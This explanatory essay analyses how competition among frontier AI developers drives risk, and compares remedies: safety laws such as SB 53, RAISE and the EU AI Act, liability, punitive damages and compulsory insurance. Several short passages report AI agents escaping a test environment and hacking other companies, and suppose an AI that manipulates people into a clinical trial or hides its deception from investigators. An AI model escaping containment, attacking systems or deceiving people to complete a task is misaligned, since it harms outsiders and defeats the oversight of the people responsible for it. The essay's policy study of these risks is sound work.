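# Governing AI risks that arise from competition among developers

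## What competition adds to AI risk, and the kinds of remedy

Competition among AI developers can lead companies and states to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. A company that spends six more months testing a model makes the model less likely to do harm but gives its competitors six months to get ahead. If every company reasons this way, they all test less than they would like. People who work on AI governance disagree about the remedy. Some think safety rules, technical standards and legal liability can limit the danger while competition continues. Others think the rewards for being first have to change, or that all developers have to slow down together.

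Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 the four largest were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them. Governing the risks of this competition became urgent that autumn because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed in July that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. In September the heads of all four developers endorsed a slower pace, a sudden agreement that Berkowitz described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

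### Accident, misuse and competition

Writers on AI risk long divided it into misuse and accidents. In a misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write phishing messages. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the person or machine that did the damage and away from the incentives further back in the chain of causes. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, and they test for structural causes by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. A better-intentioned user would have prevented the misuse, and a more patient engineer the accident. When the cause is structural, changing one agent leaves the risk about the same, because everyone else is still under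 the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was therefore an accident that originated in competitive pressure.

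*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competitive pressure as working mostly through other mechanisms and seldom starting a disaster by itself. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call it an amplifier because it shortens the time for testing, so faulty systems reach the public, and puts powerful capabilities within reach of criminals before anyone has built the defences. They distinguish it from indifference, for which their example is Ford, which kept making the Pinto after calculating that lawsuits over its fuel tank would cost less than a recall. A developer in a race may know the danger and regret it, and still be right that slowing down alone would put it at a serious disadvantage.

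For that reason, a developer's own safety programme can do only so much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The plan excludes these risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. That is a fair limit for an engineering document, but it means a company could carry out the whole plan well and still face the same pressure from its rivals.

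Nobody has measured how large the danger is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Those who rated "competitive dynamics" gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They also estimated the chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Their average estimate was 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as before, and about 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are averages of opinion, and different experts may have had different measures in mind. Adding the 16.6% to the figures for the other risks would count some catastrophes twice, because a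 race that ends in catastrophe would probably do so through a cyberattack or a system out of control, which the experts rated separately.

### An example with two developers

The logic is easiest to see in numbers. Those that follow are an illustration and not an estimate of any real risk.

Two developers share a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they choose alike, each gets 50; if only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The probability of a disaster, which would leave both with nothing, is 0 if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 30% if both are. A fast developer with a careful rival can therefore expect 68 (85% of 80), while the rival can expect 17 (85% of 20). If both are fast, each can expect 35 (70% of 50).

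| Expected payoffs (A, B) | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 17, 68 |
| A fast | 68, 17 | 35, 35 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (68 against 50) or fast (35 against 17). A gains 18 either way, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 35 each when they could have had 50 each by being careful, even though neither has made a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two developers are "racing", which means developing as fast as they can because a rival might otherwise get ahead.

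*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same process in words. A company that cuts its safety work to gain speed improves its own expected position and worsens that of the others, who then have a reason to cut theirs. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if none had, but their systems are riskier. In the table, too, the split is 50/50 whether both companies are careful or both are fast.

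Two forces produce this result. One is the prize for being ahead, which is what a developer gains by arriving before its rivals, such as market leadership. Here it raises a developer's share from 50 to 80. The other is a shared hazard, the chance of a disaster that harms every developer and the public, whoever causes it. When A joins B in being fast, the probability of disaster rises by 15 points. With equal shares, each developer's expected loss is 7.5, and A considers only its own. Without the prize, the split is always even, and each developer prefers to be careful even though the hazard remains. If the hazard is removed instead, both developers race and neither loses anything by it. With these numbers, the prize is the stronger force. A fast developer that bore the whole expected loss of 15 alone would still come out ahead of a careful rival, with 80 minus 15, or 65.

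The table leaves out a third force, which is harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it. If a disaster would cost the public 500, two fast developers impose an expected loss of 150 on people who have no part in the choice, yet the figures in the table stay the same.

### When the example holds

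The dilemma depends on the size of the risk. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, studied a similar game in which each of two players decides whether to let an AI system design its own, better successor. Going ahead gives the player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to each player. With *r* at 1/4, both go ahead and both are better off than if neither had. With *r* at 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With *r* at 3/2, even a player with no regard for the other would lose by going ahead, so neither does. The example above has a similar upper limit. If two fast developers bring twice the risk of one, a developer no longer gains by being fast once the risk from one exceeds 37.5%.

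Conitzer then changed one assumption, supposing that the danger lies in the technology itself, so that two players who go ahead create no more risk than one. At *r* = 3/2 the game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both players hold back and one in which both go ahead. A player does best to hold back if the other does, but once the other goes ahead, joining in adds no risk and brings a benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The difference matters for policy because players in a stag hunt will hold back if they are confident that the others will, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would go ahead even then. Conitzer suspects that the way risks actually add up is somewhere between the two versions.

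The 80/20 split is also open to doubt. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and know more about the market. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. Other studies examine more closely when competitors race. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a formal model, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with human players.

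Some people in the industry describe their position in these terms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He added that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research was "the right collective action". His statement matches the table exactly, but it is weak evidence about motives because a company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for its own haste.

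### Four kinds of remedy

Drug companies also compete to be first, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. In 2025, Grey and Segerie found that most of these pressures were missing for AI: regulators approved few systems before release, liability law was undeveloped, and customers could hardly judge how safe a model was. Proposed remedies differ in which part of the example they would change.

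Safety rules are legal duties that a developer must meet when it builds or releases a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and reporting incidents. Technical standards spell out how to meet them. Together they set a minimum for safety effort, which is the staff, computing power and time that a developer spends on making its systems less dangerous. In the example, they would lower the 15% and the 30%. If these fell to 5% and 10%, two fast developers could each expect 45 instead of 35. Both would still race, and the temptation to do so would grow, because being fast against a careful rival would now bring 76. Rules also have a territorial limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a state can sometimes regulate a race to the bottom among its own companies, but that no comparable authority exists above states.

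Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. With liability, a disaster would leave a developer in debt rather than with nothing. Suppose a court charges the damage to whichever developer was fast, and divides the bill if both were. Speed stops being worthwhile once the bill exceeds 120, because a 15% chance of owing 120 is an expected loss of 18, which is what a developer gains by being fast. But 120 is more than the whole prize, and the disaster has already ruined the developer that owes it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages and so is not deterred by them. Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophic failures, whose cost to a company can never exceed what the company is able to pay. Liability therefore deters most effectively when a developer would survive the harm, unless the law requires it to insure or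 set money aside beforehand.

Voluntary commitments are promises that no law compels a developer to make. Some involve collaboration, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. Others are unilateral, as when one developer slows down while its rivals remain free to continue. Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access is one voluntary commitment. A promise alone changes what each developer expects of the other but not the payoffs in the example. That is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because A gains 18 by being fast even when it is certain that B will be careful. For the promise to hold, A would have to lose more than 18 in customers, staff or reputation by breaking it. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour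 cooperation. One is trust, and the other four correspond to payoffs in the table: a high gain from joint care (the 50s), a small loss to a developer that is careful alone (from 50 to 17), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (from 50 to 68), and a bad result from joint haste (the 35s).

Structural change is any measure that alters what developers gain by being first, how many of them compete, or how fast they may all go. In the example, it would alter the 80/20 split, the number of players, or the list of choices. If the fast developer's share fell from 80 to below about 59, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. A single owner of both developers would compare the joint totals of 100, 85 and 70 and choose to be careful with both. A common rule limiting the speed of development for every developer would remove the fast option and leave each with 50.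 Structural change can overlap with safety rules. Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars for continued development, and requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe before they continue would in practice limit speed as well. Most advocates of a common rule want pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, rather than a halt.

Structural measures can also harm the public in a way that the table omits. Askell and colleagues point to price wars, which benefit customers but leave all the competing firms worse off than restraint would. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end such wars. Merging the two developers would end the race in the example but leave their customers with one seller.

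## The case for binding safety rules

Supporters of binding safety rules want developers to keep competing, but not by cutting back on safety. They often point to aviation, where a United States aircraft maker cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. A maker can't get an aircraft to market sooner by skipping a required test, so a thorough maker loses nothing to a careless one. In the example with two developers, a rule that held both to careful development would leave each of them 15 better off, so a developer can sensibly ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 when it endorsed California's safety law, which made disclosure compulsory for its competitors too. The argument depends on the rule applying to every serious rival, including any that might move to a country with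 laxer laws.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, is the fullest statement of this case by a developer. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a detailed law would probably have created pointless duties while missing the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He thinks disclosure stopped being enough in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

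Amodei now wants rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

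Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish a risk report every six months, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view. Since companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

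The framework is less definite about the power to block, offering governments several designs, some with tight limits to prevent political favouritism. Under one of these limited designs, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to ask a court for the remedy. Litigation takes time, and a developer in a race may want only a few months' delay. The framework therefore suggests faster lawsuits or provisional orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

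OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not stop a deployment. A developer with a bad evaluation might lose customers or reputation, but it could still release first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the government regulates its industry. Charlie Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, supports federal rules from outside the industry. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

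### What the laws require

The laws that legislatures have passed are milder than Amodei's proposal. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The same developers must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

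SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but each company still decides what to promise. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer under pressure from a rival could lawfully lower its standard.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that it was too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike California's law, RAISE gives a new office in the Department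 of Financial Services the power to write further rules. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

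The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers more models and has larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which no state law in the table below allows. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

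| Law | Who has the main duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
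| AI Act (EU) | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Federal attempts to override state law

The three state laws could lose much of their force if Congress or the courts set them aside. In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the US attorney general created a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws. To block a law, the group must first receive a referral from the Commerce Department, then sue and persuade a court to suspend the law, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk.

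Congress could override the state laws more directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals had displaced the RAISE Act by November, when New York opened registration for the developers it will cover.

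Trahan's own bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would replace the state laws with stronger federal ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the developer could challenge them in court. The power to suspend development and internal use goes further than blocking a release. It would cover AI systems that help build their successors, which can be dangerous before any customer has access to them.

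The bill would forbid states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. If Congress preempted state laws broadly but enacted only a weak federal law, developers would have fewer requirements to meet than they do now. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless the federal system is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed.

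### Who decides what is adequate

A law can require a developer to reduce a risk without defining how much reduction is enough. Technical standards provide that definition. A standard for biological risk, for example, might specify who tries to extract help from the model, how long they try, whether they first remove its safeguards, and what result requires the developer to add protection before release. Without such details, two companies can both report that they tested for the same danger even if one spent an afternoon and the other three months. The less thorough company would gain time without breaking the law.

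In California, developers set most of the safety standards they follow. SB 53 requires them to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not set a level of safety that these standards and practices must achieve. Some of the industry's practices come from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

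The European Union gives outsiders a larger part. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act until formal European standards are ready. Under its safety chapter, developers agree to define in advance the level of risk they will accept, report to the Commission on each model, and in most cases have outside evaluators examine it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

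Aviation standards can be far more precise than the FRONTIER Act. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system only if its probability is about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The Act's nearest equivalent requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet measure either reliably, so a developer that expects enormous benefits could use this test to justify considerable danger. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and much of the law's effect would depend on what it wrote.

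### How large a fine would deter racing

In the example, being fast gains a developer 18. Suppose that a rule forbids being fast and that a regulator fines any developer it catches. The rule deters racing only if

chance of detection × fine > 18.

If the regulator always detects a breach, a fine just above 18 is enough. If it detects half of them, the fine must exceed 36. If it detects one in ten, the fine must exceed 180, which is more than the whole prize. Inspectors and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer) can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine. A fine has an advantage over liability because a regulator can impose it before a disaster, while the company can still pay.

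Real fines are much smaller. RAISE's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Suppose that, in the example, the 50 a developer expects when both are careful corresponds to one year's revenue of $500 million. The gain of 18 from being fast is then worth $180 million. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would offset less than 1% of that gain. The EU's 3% would come to about $15 million, a twelfth of the gain, and a fine would have to exceed 36% of revenue to deter. Other assumptions about the value of being first would change these results, but they would have to be very different for $1 million to be enough.

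Daily fines add up faster. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, the fines for a single violation would reach $180 million in 18 days. The Act's ordinary fines, of up to $1 million a day, would take about six months to reach that total.

Unlike a fine, a power to block release deters racing by taking away the lead itself. Suppose the regulator sometimes stops a fast developer, which then ends up with the latecomer's 20 instead of the leader's 80. Against a careful rival, being fast is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being blocked exceeds about 35%. The government wouldn't need to collect an enormous fine, but its tests would have to identify models that developers had rushed. This deterrent is the strongest reason to prefer Amodei's proposal to the existing state laws as a remedy for racing.

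All of these calculations assume that the rule forbids rushing. The state laws instead punish a developer for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and a developer can do all three while moving as fast as it likes.

### What compliance has shown so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with any record of compliance, and most of that record is confidential. Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. The state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported or how serious they were.

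Published frameworks are easier to check, but they are weak evidence that the law changed anything. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun to publish them voluntarily. It wanted more consistent reporting, and whether the law has achieved this is now in dispute. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This remains an allegation, but SB 53 makes such an omission a possible legal violation rather than only a broken promise.

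SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, the hacking by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe of more than $1 billion. A hack that injures nobody and causes less damage than that will usually meet neither condition.

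California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted anyway. His office reports in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. In November it sued the company, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims about deceptive safety statements and public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the community. The state sued about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick. But both kinds of claim existed long before SB 53, so the lawsuit is limited evidence that the new law deters anyone.

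### Slow legislatures and influential companies

Critics say that rules will always lag behind the technology. Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary policy, that 95% of a company's compliance work can end up going to listed requirements that matter little, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy, but a legislature may need years to amend a law. Computing thresholds also become outdated. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Its own proposal nine months later used a threshold ten times lower.

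The usual reply is that legislators should set the duties and let an agency update the details. New York has done this by giving its new office the power to write rules. California has a weaker version. Its Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. An agency can move faster than a legislature, though it can't write a useful test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Amodei also expects that governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. By November 2026, someone had proposed limiting the speed of development.

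Another worry is that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting expensive requirements to keep out smaller rivals. The revenue thresholds address this fairly well, since a start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of the duties. In California the more visible problem was that the law was weakened. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded changes to SB 53 that reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. That last change made it easier for an incident like OpenAI's to fall outside the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern across the United States, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly copied what companies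 were already doing.

Supporters reply that a modest law can be a first step. Illinois adopted compulsory audits less than a year after California passed a law without them, and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. But stronger rules would give companies more reason to influence the people who apply them, as happened in aviation. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report (2020) that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's decisions and that the FAA's oversight had failed.

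Anthropic's proposals for pooled funding and random assignment would make AI evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report to Congress on whether its licensed verifiers were independent of the industry. Both plans need many more qualified evaluators than exist today, and Anthropic concedes that the field is not yet mature.

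## The case for liability and insurance

People who favour liability would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm that follows. Legislators need to know which precautions are adequate to write a safety rule, and nobody knows this well for frontier AI. Courts awarding damages instead have to establish what happened and how much harm it caused. Developers who expect to pay large damages have a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions, and to keep testing as long as the harm prevented by further tests outweighs their expense. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers know far more than regulators about what their systems can do, and that liability makes them act on that knowledge.

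Liability also applies to decisions that the state laws leave to the company, such as how fast to move, because completing the paperwork would not excuse a developer from paying for a disaster. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore disagrees with three scholars who see tort law (the law under which people sue for injuries) mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives.

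### What a developer would owe

Most injury claims in the United States depend on negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil points out that courts usually examine reasonable care narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a large car. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around the model's safeguards, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

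Negligence liability is particularly weak in a race among developers, because a shortcut that every developer takes can come to look like standard practice. Courts may still find a whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them. But the claimant has to persuade the court that the usual practice was unreasonable, which is hard when experts disagree about what good practice is.

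Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 study of AI and tort law, considers strict liability for physical harm possible and perhaps desirable, since it would make lawsuits cheaper, but observes that tort law has mostly moved away from it.

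Punitive damages come on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

In the example with two developers, damages above 120 would outweigh the 18 that a developer gains by being fast, assuming strict liability. Under negligence, claimants also have to prove carelessness, and if they succeed only one time in four, the damages must exceed 480.

A disaster that cost the public 500 would exceed both thresholds. Under strict liability, a fast developer with a careful rival would expect to owe 75 (15% of 500) and earn only 68. The best result liability can offer is that both developers would then choose to be careful without a regulator telling them how fast to go or which tests to run.

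Negligence has one advantage over strict liability, which is that it deters rushing more strongly when the standard of care is clear. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing harm of 200, and a fast one has a 15% chance. Under strict liability, the careful developer expects to pay 10 and the fast one 30, so rushing costs an extra 20. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing and the fast one still expects to pay 30, so rushing costs an extra 30. When courts can't define a clear standard, strict liability is the better choice.

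### When the developer cannot pay

A disaster would destroy a developer's share of the prize, so the developer could pay damages only from its other assets. If those assets were worth 60, its expected loss from a judgment would be 9, half of what it gains by being fast.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the first formal analysis of this difficulty. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In Shavell's model, care costs *x*, and an accident that would cause a loss *L* has probability *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises

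*x* + *p(x)L*.

An injurer who is liable for the loss but has assets *y* smaller than *L* will instead minimise

*x* + *p(x)y*.

The smaller *y* is, the less the injurer spends on care, and below some level it spends nothing.

Shavell identified two problems that arise when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that it should not build, because an accident could cause billions of dollars in damage. Once the plant is built, the company may also spend too little on safety. Negligence reduces the second problem because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely, so it will sometimes take that care even if it could not pay for the whole accident.

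The richest frontier developers could pay large judgments without going bankrupt. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. Liability would affect such companies more than it would a start-up with few assets to lose.

That difference could distort a race. Suppose that A has 200 in other assets, B has none, and a disaster would cost the public 500. Liability will make A careful whatever B does, but B will still be fast because it has nothing a court could take. The reckless developer therefore has the lead, and A can expect 17 and B 68, as if no liability existed.

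### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Because courts can't collect after such a catastrophe, he argues that they should punish developers by charging them for the risk earlier, when they survive a smaller accident that reveals it.

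Suppose, for example, that a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those who were harmed. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger danger, because a system that deceives people to complete a task might have waited for a chance to do much greater harm.

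In the example, suppose that being fast also brings a 60% chance of a smaller accident, which the developer survives. An award of just over 30 would outweigh the gain of 18, because 60% of 30 is 18. Even a developer with half the prize could pay that. If the chance were only 10%, the award would have to exceed 180. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages work less well when smaller accidents are rare. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks, and he suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

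American law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did harm of 2, a punitive award of nine times that amount would bring the total to 20, less than the 30 needed. Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that never happened.

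Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a company could train a model to avoid only the kinds of deception that investigators usually notice. Weil concedes this danger and would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. This condition is sensible, but applying it requires the technical knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

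### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a risk-based premium spreads the expected loss over time, so a company pays for a possible disaster while it is still solvent. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against a bill it could never pay. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses the victims would otherwise have borne.

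Harvard's notice of a talk by Weil (2026) describes insurance requirements that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the example, a fast developer with 500 of cover would pay a premium of 75 and a careful one would pay nothing, so neither would race. The fast developer would also owe the premium immediately, whereas a lawsuit might come years after the winner had taken the market.

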